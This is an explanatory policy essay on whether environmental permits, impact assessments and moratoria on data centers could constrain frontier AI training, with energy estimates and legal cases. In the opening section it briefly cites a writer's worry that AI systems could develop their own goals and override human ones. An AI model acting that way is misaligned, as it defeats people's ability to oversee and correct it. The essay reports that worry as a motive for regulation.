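# Using data-center environmental law to reach AI training

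## What is being proposed, and what does environmental law regulate?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips work in parallel, usually for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) until they fit a large body of data. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes training from fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a narrower task with much less computation, and from inference, which is the use of a model to answer users. Most of this work happens in data centers, which are buildings full of servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. A data center may run no AI at all, since the same kind of building also hosts banking, shopping and video streaming. AI made up only about a quarter of data-center workloads in 2025,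 according to Nat Purser, a policy advocate at Public Knowledge, in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*.

Some people want to influence AI training because they worry about what the resulting models could do. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum first issued in July 2024 by the legal research institute LawAI, lists the dangers that governments had begun to discuss: models that help terrorists or hostile states acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, spread persuasive misinformation on a huge scale, or carry out devastating cyberattacks on infrastructure. Andy Masley, a writer who fears advanced AI but is sceptical of the campaign against data centers, adds the possibility of a permanent totalitarian government or AI systems that develop their own goals and override ours. Preventing these harms is the safety goal, which is separate from preventing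 the harms a data center causes as a building, such as smoke, noise or a falling water table.

The obvious way to regulate AI training would be a law written for that purpose. LawAI sketches a regime that would track and license AI chips and the creation of frontier models (those at the leading edge of capability), and license the release of those models. In its memorandum, LawAI concedes that this would almost certainly need new legislation, which could be years away, so it looks for legal hooks, which are existing duties or powers that apply to an activity and could be used to influence it. The best-known hook is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about industrial supply. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 relied on it to require developers of powerful models to report on their training, security and test results, until President Trump revoked the order in January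 2025. LawAI deliberately searched widely, even considering the Atomic Energy Act and the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. None of the authorities named in its abstract is an environmental statute, which suggests how indirect the environmental route is.

### The argument

The proposal is to reach AI training through the data center, using footprint laws. A footprint law is any law that applies to a facility because of its physical effects or its use of resources (energy, emissions, water, noise and land).

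1. Training a frontier model takes a very large facility.
2. A very large facility needs permits, environmental assessments and reports.
3. So whoever controls the permits, assessments and reports has some control over training.

Both premises are reasonably well supported. Masley estimates that frontier training happens at maybe a dozen campuses, and a single run uses so much energy that it is hard to see how it could happen in an ordinary office basement. People who want to build faster agree with the second premise. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, complains of a "whole host of environmental laws" obstructing the multi-gigawatt sites it expects frontier training to need, and describes the exemptions and waivers a government could use to get around them if it wanted to move quickly.

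The conclusion is too vague, because "some control" could mean almost anything. A moratorium (a temporary legal ban on approving or building a class of projects) would affect AI capabilities only indirectly, and its effect would weaken at each step. Purser calls it a double-bank shot: "regulating buildings, in order to constrain compute, in order to pause capabilities."

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives the usual reasons why regulators like to use compute, or computing capacity, to regulate AI: they can measure it, detect it and exclude people from it, and a few chip makers control the supply. Data centers are detectable, but a county that refuses a permit excludes the developer only from that county. Purser points to Singapore, which paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022 while construction continued across the region, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon committing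 billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single US state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if none of the blocked projects moved elsewhere.

Limiting compute also does not necessarily limit capabilities, because a company short of capacity chooses what to cut and can slow its service to customers before it cuts training. Masley concludes that restrictions on new sites mostly hurt deployment. This inference about how companies would behave is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured it.

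Both objections are strongest for sites that haven't been built yet. A campus with its chips installed and a training run in progress cannot move to Malaysia in a week. Masley grants that a restriction on one of the dozen training campuses would matter more than a ban on new construction elsewhere. The argument for using environmental law therefore looks stronger for laws that govern how a facility operates than for laws that govern whether it is built, but most of the political effort has gone into restricting construction.

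Line 3 can also be read as a way to gain leverage rather than to slow construction. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) says outright that a moratorium is not the end goal but something to trade for democratic control over AI. A reply in the same magazine that month, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" and building oversight the real challenge. Displacement still matters if the aim is to bargain, but for a different reason. The threat to withhold a permit is worth about as much as it would cost the developer to go somewhere else.

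### What a law can do, and what it attaches to

A law can control a project by making the company reveal facts about it, delaying it, imposing conditions on it, or stopping it.

The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) can make information about a project public, delay the project, impose conditions on it, or stop it. The directive governs environmental impact assessment (EIA), the study of a project's likely environmental effects that a developer must complete before approval. The developer's report, which the public can read, must describe the project's site, design, size, likely significant effects and reasonable alternatives. Public consultation on the report takes at least 30 days, and screening, the preliminary decision on whether the project needs a full assessment, can take 90 days or, in exceptional cases, longer. A decision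 to approve the project must set out any environmental conditions. The developer may not proceed without "development consent", so a refusal stops the project.

Permit conditions can also let a government stop a data center years after approving it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, urges American local governments to create a separate conditional use permit for data centers, with terms the developer must meet. The local government can revoke the permit at any point in the life of the property if the owner breaks those terms.

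Opposition to data centers coincided with the delay or cancellation of at least 75 American projects, worth more than $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by the research firm Data Center Watch reported in Fortune (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same quarter. The project count does not separate delays from cancellations, and it covers data centers of every kind. Masley (2026) knew of no frontier training campus that had been blocked.

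Laws also differ in whether they apply to a building, a piece of equipment or an activity. Most footprint laws apply to buildings or equipment. The EIA directive defines a "project" as construction works, other installations or schemes, or interventions in the landscape. American air law is similar. Under the Clean Air Act's *Standards of performance for new stationary sources*, a "stationary source" is a building, structure, facility or installation that emits or may emit a pollutant, and an owner who operates a new source in violation of the standards for it breaks the law. Permit rules also cover individual machines. The Code of Federal Regulations defines an "emissions unit" as any part or activity of a stationary source that emits or could emit a regulated pollutant.

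The word "activity" in that last definition might seem to cover AI training, as might the phrase "change in the method of operation" in the Clean Air Act. As worded, the Act counts such a change to a source as a modification only if it increases emissions of a pollutant or adds a new one. Starting a training run on grid power adds no emissions at the site. If the servers run on the company's own gas turbines, starting a run may well add emissions, and the law then applies to the turbines.

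Environmental limits on a data center apply regardless of what its chips compute. If the operator ended a training run and rented the same chips, at the same power, to a film studio for rendering, the air permit, noise limit and water allowance would stay the same. A rule that applies to AI training would not cover the rendering. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes bills proposed in several countries that would require developers to notify the government before a frontier training run and share safety test results afterwards. The EU's AI Act also regulates training, using a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit for counting training computation) that is the same whichever building houses the run.

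A rule's purpose does not determine what it attaches to, though. The same 2025 paper lists the reporting of large data centers among the duties in a safety regime, so a rule with a safety goal can attach to a building. EU energy law already has a building-level reporting duty with an environmental purpose. Ebert and colleagues explain that it covers every data center whose installed computing equipment demands at least 500 kilowatts, and that operators must report information such as energy and water consumption, temperature settings and the use of waste heat. A regulator can learn from these figures how big a site is and how heavily it is used, but would need other information to tell whether it is being used for a training run and what is being trained.

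Laws that regulate a data center's environmental footprint are poorly targeted at AI safety. They affect a dangerous training run as much as a harmless one of the same size, and they affect a dangerous run less if it is efficient.

Some scholars want environmental duties for AI because they care about its environmental footprint. Hacker (2023), in *Sustainable AI Regulation*, proposes restrictions on training and caps on consumption to limit AI's effect on the climate and water supplies. Şimşek, in *Information is Physical*, examines impact assessments before deployment and public-interest thresholds for consumption. A legal scholar writing for Global Government Forum (2026) objects that AI laws around the world often ignore environmental harm. An article on the Oxford University Press blog (2024) describes a "Trojan horse" in the AI Act, whose wording on fundamental rights arguably brings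 environmental protection into the assessment of AI risks. A safety advocate might welcome several of the same instruments, especially a cap on training, but for a different purpose, since a dangerous model trained entirely on hydropower would largely meet Hacker's standard but not the safety advocate's at all.

### One order, three reasons

Footprint laws serve environmental ends, so anyone who hopes they will also serve a safety goal has to say what reasons the official applying them should have. Suppose a company is training a frontier model at its new 100 MW data center on the edge of a town. The site is 200 times the EU reporting threshold, though small compared with the multi-gigawatt campuses now under discussion. The company relies on gas turbines until its grid connection is ready. The county's air agency orders the turbines shut off until the company has final permits, and the training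 run stops for four months. The order and the delay are the same in each version below.

In one version, the agency enforces the law for the law's own purpose. The company never applied for permits, its fumes drift over nearby houses, and the director would send the same order to a cement works. The delay to training is a side effect. A similar dispute over air pollution arose in Memphis, where the AI company xAI runs a data center near the neighbourhood of Boxtown. Di Donato (2025) recounts in *AI Training, Data Centers, and the Right to a Healthy Environment* that the Southern Environmental Law Center sent xAI a formal notice in June 2025 on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The notice alleged that the company had installed and was running dozens of gas turbines without permits, in violation of the Clean Air Act, and demanded that it stop.

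The director could also have mixed motives. The permits are still missing and the fumes are just as bad, but the director would probably have let a cement works run at a reduced level while its application went through. The director orders a full shutdown here because they also fear what the model might help people do. Both reasons are sincere. Public advocacy on data centers is full of such mixed motives, often stated openly. AI Now's policy toolkit says that communities can use its recommendations on water, energy and air both to limit a data center's impacts and to restrict development they do not want. In February 2026 a statement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, called the environmental impact very real but not the only concern. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes land-use fights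 as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life.

The last version is pretext, where the stated reason for an official act is not the real one. Here the turbines meet every emission limit, and the only defect is a missing signature on a form. The agency lets hospitals and factories correct this defect by post while their turbines keep running. The director wants the training run to end, says so in an email to a colleague, and writes "air quality" on the order. Courts' tests for pretext differ from one legal system to another, but courts would want to know about the email and the lenient treatment of everyone else. Without the fear of AI, this director would not have issued an order, while the director with mixed motives would still have issued one, though perhaps a milder one.

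## How large is the footprint of a training run?

Companies rarely publish how much electricity a training run used, but the amount of computation gives a fair estimate. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts training runs for recent frontier models at about 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the EU AI Act's threshold.

1. **Computing time.** Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Then 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours of work for one chip. Many chips share the work, so the unit is the chip-hour.
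2. **Energy.** Suppose each chip, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws 1.4 kW. Then 69 million chip-hours × 1.4 kW = 97 million kWh, or 97 GWh.
3. **Power.** A run of 100 days lasts 2,400 hours, and 97 GWh ÷ 2,400 hours is about 40 MW. The company needs about 29,000 chips.

Everything scales in proportion, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours and 9.7 GWh, or about 4 MW for 100 days.

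### How the assumptions move the answer

The assumed speed is about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which is a little high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) on the H800, a version of the chip with the same peak but slower memory and connections. It assumes a lower percentage for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback. At 15% the run would need 262 GWh, though this overstates the energy somewhat, because a chip waiting for data draws less than its full power. Coarser number formats would reduce the energy. On Denain and Wu's figures, 8-bit arithmetic raises the H800's peak by about half, which would cut the energy by a third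 if everything else stayed the same.

OpenAI's disclosures offer a check on the 1.4 kW figure. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and estimates that its computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to about 1.7 million. That works out to 1.9 kW per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 kW in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, these gigawatts most likely count only the computing equipment. Cooling and losses add another 20 to 40%, which brings the 2025 figure to 1.3 to 1.5 kW. Epoch AI also estimates that a data center built around Nvidia's newer GB200 systems needs 2.44 watts in total for every watt that reaches the chips. Applying that ratio to the H100, which Nvidia rates at 700 watts, would give a higher figure of 1.7 kW.

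The 1.4 kW figure describes an average fleet at the end of 2025, not the best chips a company can buy now. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by 40% a year. Site records show a similar rate. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, and its *AI energy use* reports that the center's electrical power has doubled every ten. This implies about 43% more computation per watt each year. Another year of progress at this rate would reduce the 1.4 kW to about 1.0 kW for the same computation, and the run's energy use to 69 GWh.

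Spreading a training run over more time does not change the total energy it uses, but it lowers the power it draws, which matters more legally. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. A company that spread a run of 10^26 FLOP over nine months would need only 15 MW.

| Case (10^26 FLOP unless stated) | Energy | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Base case, 100 days | 97 GWh | 40 MW |
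| 10^25 FLOP | 9.7 GWh | 4 MW |
| Late-2026 chips (1.0 kW for the same computation) | 69 GWh | 29 MW |
| 1.7 kW per chip | 119 GWh | 49 MW |
| Chips at 15% of peak speed | 262 GWh | 109 MW |
| Nine months instead of 100 days | 97 GWh | 15 MW |

### The largest runs and the largest sites

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Under the base case, that run would have used about 490 GWh. Ostrovsky compares its energy use to that of a town of 4,000 Americans over a year. If the comparison counts all their energy and not just electricity, that is roughly 300 GWh, which is reasonably close to the base-case figure for such a crude method.

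Epoch AI found that the largest training runs drew more than 100 MW and that this figure had grown 2.2-fold a year. It forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. In August 2026, Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a chart built on Epoch's database, still showed just over 100 MW. That is probably too low for the newest models, because a run is recorded only when outsiders can work out its size, and the available sites have become far larger than 100 MW.

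Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic as the largest AI data center in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of computing equipment. Colossus 2 followed with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The order of the three sites is uncertain, since about one estimate in five misses the true value by more than a factor of 1.4. The figures are capacities, not measured consumption, and a campus may divide its chips among many jobs, so a single training run may use less power than they suggest.

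A run of 10^26 FLOP is a small job for campuses this size. *Today's largest data center…* (Lee, 2025) calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could do 10^26 FLOP in about six days. Lee expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, at which rate 10^26 FLOP would take about 15 hours. A single run can't use every chip on a campus perfectly, so it would take longer, but even several times 15 hours is much shorter than the 90 days that EU law allows just for screening a building project.

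Water use is harder to connect to a particular training run. Colossus 1, the Memphis site where xAI trained Grok 4, is unusual because its utility bills are public. The Daily Memphian's *What a year's worth of xAI power bills tell us* (2025) reported a peak of about 381,000 gallons a day between August 3 and September 4, 2025, against early projections of more than a million. That would supply about 4,600 people at the American average of 82 gallons per person a day for household use. But xAI had released Grok 4 in July, so the peak came after that model's training had ended. Summer heat, new experiments or more customers could each explain the peak, and the bills don't show which did.

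A site's water bill also leaves out the water that power stations use to generate its electricity. Operators can trade water use against electricity use, since air cooling generally saves water but uses more energy (Curtin 2026, *Data Center Resource Consumption, Policy Priorities, and Regulatory Intervention*). Two companies could therefore do identical training runs and leave quite different footprints.

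### Where the legal thresholds fall

Three size thresholds show which training runs a footprint law could reach. The EU's reporting duty starts at 500 kW of computing equipment. Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, covers sites above 20 MW that have high-density racks or liquid cooling. Texas's *S.B. No. 6* regulates the grid connection of new or expanded loads above 75 MW at a single site, and the state's utility commission may set a lower threshold. The table gives the largest 100-day run that would fit under each threshold if the site did nothing else.

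| Rule | Threshold | Largest run, base case | Largest run, late-2026 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting | 500 kW (computing equipment only) | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| US Senate bill | 20 MW | 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Texas large-load law | 75 MW | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

The EU threshold is low enough to cover any site that could plausibly host frontier training, along with many that couldn't. The Texas threshold would miss a dedicated site for a 10^26 FLOP run. Epoch AI dates the first run of that size to Grok 3 in February 2025 and expects about 30 models to have passed it by the start of 2027. But companies train on campuses far above 75 MW, so the gap matters less than it seems to. The Senate bill also covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", regardless of power, so its 20 MW threshold matters mainly where the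 use of the site is in doubt.

A fixed threshold in megawatts also allows larger training runs over time. If chips keep improving by 40% a year, the largest run that fits under it doubles in size about every two years.

### Does a larger footprint mean a more dangerous model?

Training a model with 10^26 FLOP currently takes tens of megawatts for months. A small footprint is therefore good evidence that a company isn't doing such a run, but a large footprint is much weaker evidence that it is.

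Training computation is an unreliable measure of capability. Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Epoch AI recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training computation. A megawatt limit would have treated xAI as by far the more dangerous company.

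Algorithms can also improve suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen text, and found that the error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks the most likely explanation is the less dramatic one that two years of research took effect at once while OpenAI scaled up its computation. An electricity meter would register the extra computation but not the research. Whatever the explanation, the power of the largest sites has not grown anywhere near seven times faster than before.

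OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants developers to use this prediction error, called pretraining loss, as a shared measure for safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that it tracks the underlying progress of AI. Pretraining loss comes from testing the model itself, so it is much closer to capability than electricity use is. But it can miss large differences in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

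The final run is also a small part of the computation a company uses to produce a model. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, over roughly the following year. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. But spending is arguably the better guide to energy use, because a company pays for chip-hours and a poorly used chip still draws power. At OpenAI's ratio, a final run of 97 GWh would imply about 1,000 GWh of research computation in total.

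Footprint laws have a partial advantage over rules that apply only to a large final training run, because a limit on a site's power also constrains the experiments in which researchers learn what works. But a company under such a limit could drop half its experiments and still finish the final run on time.

AI's power demand splits roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, according to Epoch AI. The same chips can often switch between these uses, so it is hard to tell from a site's total power demand how much goes to each. The company named on the permit may also not be the one using the site. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 as owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) but used by Anthropic, a competitor.

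A run also doesn't have to stay at one site. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI. A report summarised in Epoch AI's guide works through a 10 GW run divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. Each of those dozen sites would still draw over 800 MW, far above every threshold in the table. Splitting helps a developer avoid thresholds only with much smaller runs. A 100 MW run split equally between two sites would stay below the Texas limit, and a 40 MW run split equally among three would stay below the Senate bill's 20 MW, unless a court read the bill's phrase "otherwise connected sites" to include sites joined by a fiber-optic link. For the largest runs, the more important effect of splitting is to divide authority over the run. A county that shuts down one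 of twelve sites removes only a twelfth of the computing power, and the developer may be able to continue more slowly with the rest.

Emissions are the worst proxy because a company can remove most of them without changing the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) lists Microsoft's agreement to buy power from a restarted nuclear unit of about 800 MW at Three Mile Island, and Google's similar deal for the 616 MW Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Microsoft's unit alone could power twenty training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once with almost no carbon emissions. In Memphis, by contrast, Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide rose around Colossus 1 after xAI installed its gas turbines.

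## When does a data center need an environmental impact assessment?

An environmental impact assessment comes before construction, so it is usually the earliest point at which the law can delay a data center. In most countries, though, the law only requires that a project's effects be studied. In the United States, the main such law is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. The US Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989) that NEPA requires agencies to make informed decisions, even if those decisions are unwise. The EU's Court of Justice read the EIA directive in much the same way in *Leth* (2013). An authority may therefore approve a very harmful project if it has described the harm honestly. Assessment laws constrain projects by making facts public, taking up time, and letting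 a court annul an approval granted without the required study.

### From application to court

Suppose the company has not yet built its 100 MW site on the edge of the town. A full procedure would go like this:

1. Trigger. The company asks an authority for a permission that the assessment law covers. If it needs no such permission, the procedure never starts.
2. Screening. The authority decides, from a fairly short description, whether the site's likely effects are significant enough to need a full assessment.
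3. Scope. The authority settles which effects and alternatives the company must study.
4. Public comment. Residents and other agencies can dispute the company's findings.
5. Decision. The authority weighs the findings and comments, then approves or refuses the site.
6. Court review. Opponents ask a court to annul the decision, typically because the authority skipped a step or gave inadequate reasons. If they win, the authority decides again, and it may approve the same site with better reasons.

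A lawsuit over an environmental review can take longer than the review itself. For Project Skyway, a data center planned in Pine Island, Minnesota, the city opened its review on March 18, 2025, held two 30-day comment periods, and approved the result on September 16 (Minnesota District Court, 2026). The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (MCEA) sued. About eight months after the approval, a judge ordered the developers to pause construction until the court could hear the challenge, according to *Minnesota Court Rules Faribault Data Center Review Violated the Law*, an article for MCEA (Horner, 2026). A challenge can take years even if it fails. Irish planners approved a data center near Ennis in 2024, but the Supreme Court didn't refuse the last application to appeal until October 2026, as The Irish Times reported in *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre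 in Ennis* (2026).

A new training run in an existing building would not normally require an environmental impact assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2011 case about Brussels Airport that renewing a permit to operate is not a "project" if it involves no physical works. Loading a new model onto installed chips also involves no physical works.

A court might still interrupt a training run if it annulled the building's approval after the servers were on. In *Wells* (2004), the Court of Justice required national authorities to remedy a missing assessment, for example by suspending the consent. An American precedent is less helpful to opponents. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld the annulment of an easement for the Dakota Access oil pipeline because the government had not prepared a full assessment, but it reversed an order to shut the pipeline down, so oil kept flowing. A company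 with a finished data center would surely cite that case.

### Why NEPA often doesn't apply

NEPA covers "major Federal actions", and a private data center on private land may not involve one. The Congressional Research Service explains that state and local governments mostly decide where data centers go, and that no single federal permit applies to all of them. If the 100 MW site buys power from the grid, avoids wetlands and takes no federal money, NEPA probably doesn't apply to it.

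The federal government usually becomes involved through energy or land. According to the Congressional Research Service, restarting the Three Mile Island reactor for Microsoft needs a nuclear license, the gas pipeline for a 4.5 GW plant at Homer City, Pennsylvania, needs a federal certificate, and Google's geothermal supplier in Utah needed approval to drill on federal land. Each of these approvals can trigger NEPA. By contrast, the pipeline for Amazon's fuel cells in Columbus, Ohio, stays within one state, so it falls under state jurisdiction. Even when a federal agency does approve a pipeline, it may not have to study the data center the pipeline supplies.

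Running the site on gas turbines would not trigger NEPA review either. Congress exempted actions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA in 1974, and state or local agencies issue most air permits anyway.

President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), tries to shrink NEPA's role further. It covers data centers that need more than 100 MW of new load "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation." A site that needs exactly 100 MW falls outside this definition, so its developer has a reason to plan for slightly more. The order is an instrument of environmental law that explicitly names AI training, but its purpose is to get training sites built faster.

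The order relies heavily on categorical exclusions, which let an agency skip individual study of a type of action that normally has no significant environmental effect. Agencies had ten days to list their existing exclusions, and the White House Council on Environmental Quality was to coordinate new ones. The order also presumes that federal loans, grants or tax incentives worth less than half of a project's cost do not trigger NEPA. A company could therefore borrow 49% of a data center's cost from the government and still be presumed to need no federal assessment. For projects that do need federal permits, the order offers entry to the FAST-41 program, which publishes a timetable for a project's permits and tracks whether agencies keep to it.

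The order also opens federal land to data centers. DLA Piper's *New White House AI Action Plan and EO* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy named four sites the next day, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. Leasing federal land is a federal action, so using one of these sites may make NEPA apply to a project that would otherwise have avoided it. The developer would then depend on the exclusions to keep the study short.

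Agencies have begun to carry out the order. According to Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), the Army Corps of Engineers now names data centers in its nationwide permits, which give advance approval for routine work in rivers and wetlands, and the Environmental Protection Agency has loosened several air rules. NEPA's requirements were already loosening. A 2023 amendment gave agencies two years to finish a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment. Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* describes how the White House council rescinded its NEPA regulations in February 2025 and left each agency to write its own procedures.

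But an executive order can't amend a statute. A court could still find that a particular loan gives the government real control over a project, or that an agency created an exclusion without good evidence. Arnold & Porter warns that developers who rely on the new rules risk having a court strike those rules down.

### State law and the Archer ruling

Many states have their own version of NEPA. For most data centers, these laws matter more than NEPA because they can apply to the state and local approvals that a private site needs anyway. But Texas and Tennessee, which host the Abilene and Colossus 2 campuses, have no general equivalent.

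In Minnesota, how much environmental study a data center needs can depend on its type of backup generator. Minnesota Business First Stop (2026), a state service for companies, says that more than 50 MW of gas-fired backup requires an environmental assessment, while more than 80 MW of diesel requires a full environmental impact statement. If the 100 MW site had enough generators to cover its whole load, switching them from diesel to gas would avoid the full statement.

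The leading American ruling on whether a city may skip the full study also comes from Minnesota. Archer Datacenters plans up to 500,000 square feet of buildings on 84 acres in Faribault, according to MPR News' *Appeals court rules against Faribault* (2026). The city screened the project with a worksheet and decided in August 2025 that no environmental impact statement was needed. MCEA challenged the decision, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals reversed it on June 8, 2026.

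The court found fault with almost every part of the city's reasoning. Bench & Bar of Minnesota (2026), the state bar association's magazine, reports that the city had too little evidence about air quality and noise. The city had also recorded nothing about how the project's effects would add to those of other developments, so the court was "left to guess" about them. Estimated greenhouse gas emissions fell by 98% between the draft and the revised worksheet, and the city never explained why, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *In re Approving the Findings of Fact and Record of Decision*. Horner reports that the city admitted during the case that its low estimate assumed a data center would use no more electricity than a typical warehouse. MCEA estimates that the site could need as much energy each day as the city of St. Cloud.

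The city and Archer argued that later permits would protect the environment even if the worksheet lacked detail. The court rejected this argument. The ruling matters well beyond Faribault because developers often want to settle the details of power and cooling after approval. An authority that accepts the ruling has to get those details before approving a project. An outsider would need the same details to estimate how large a training run the site could support.

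The court told the city either to require a full statement or to postpone its decision for up to 30 days, or longer if the parties agreed, to collect the missing information. Archer said it still did not expect to need a full statement, CBS News' *Development of data center in Faribault slowed by Minnesota Court of Appeals* reported. The ruling is nonprecedential, so other Minnesota courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

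### How EU law covers projects it doesn't name

The annexes of the EU's EIA directive list the types of project it covers. Data centers are not on the list, so the directive covers a data center only if it falls under another listed category.

Annex I lists projects that always need a full assessment, including power stations and other combustion installations with a heat output of at least 300 MW. Diesel generators turn roughly 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so generators with about 120 MW of electrical output would reach that threshold. A 100 MW site with some spare generators could therefore need a full assessment because of its emergency generators, if the authority counts them all as one installation.

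A data center is more likely to fall under Annex II, which lists projects that need screening, including "industrial estate development projects", "urban development projects" and smaller power plants. Each member state may screen case by case or set its own size thresholds, so the same data center could need a full assessment in one country but not in another. The Court of Justice has read the directive broadly since *Kraaijeveld* (1996), so it is risky for an authority to argue that a large campus fits under no heading.

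The European Commission wants to speed up approval. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create "data centre acceleration zones" with easier permit procedures, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The aim is to triple the EU's data-center capacity within five to seven years while keeping the new sites sustainable. The Parliament and the Council of member governments must both agree to the proposal. In December 2025 the Commission had also proposed a more general regulation to speed up environmental assessments.

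Such zones might work like those in EU renewable energy law, where authorities assess an area for wind or solar power in advance and most projects inside it then avoid a full assessment of their own. If data-center zones followed that model, opponents would have to object when the authority drew the zone, perhaps years before they knew which company would build there or what it would use the chips for.

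### What opponents won at Iver and Cerrillos

Britain kept EIA rules derived from the EU directive after Brexit, and a case over a 90 MW data center at Iver, in Buckinghamshire, tested them. The local council refused permission, but the government overruled it in July 2025 without requiring an EIA. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, then challenged the decision in court.

In January 2026 the government conceded that its permission should not stand. It had decided that the project needed no EIA partly because the developer promised measures such as buying low-carbon energy, but the permission did not require the developer to keep all of those promises. Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over “serious logical error” in data centre approval* quotes a letter in which government lawyers called this a "serious logical error". The government did not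 accept that it had to assess the climate emissions from running the computers, which would have mattered more for AI.

The law firm Gowling WLG thought the High Court would almost certainly quash the permission and that the developer could lose two years or more. But the developer kept fighting, and in April 2026 it accepted a contract with the council that would make its environmental measures binding, according to Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026). It is unclear whether the court quashed the permission. Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026) acknowledged that residents still faced a data center they did not want.

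About nine months passed between the approval and the developer's concession. A 90 MW site could use about 590 GWh of electricity in that time, enough for six training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the 97 GWh per run estimated above. A nine-month delay in opening would reduce training by that much only if the company would have trained models at the site and could not rent chips elsewhere.

Opponents of Google's planned data center in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, got more of the design changed. Chile's environmental authorities approved the project in 2020. In February 2024, an environmental court in Santiago partly annulled the approval because the assessment had not properly considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. In September 2024, Google said it would start a new application and use air cooling, which was a substantial victory for people worried about water.

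### Harm across a border

International law can also require an assessment. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The International Court of Justice held that a state must assess a proposed industrial activity that risks significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. It left the content of the assessment largely to national law. The court found that Uruguay had failed to notify and consult properly, but did not order the completed mill to close.

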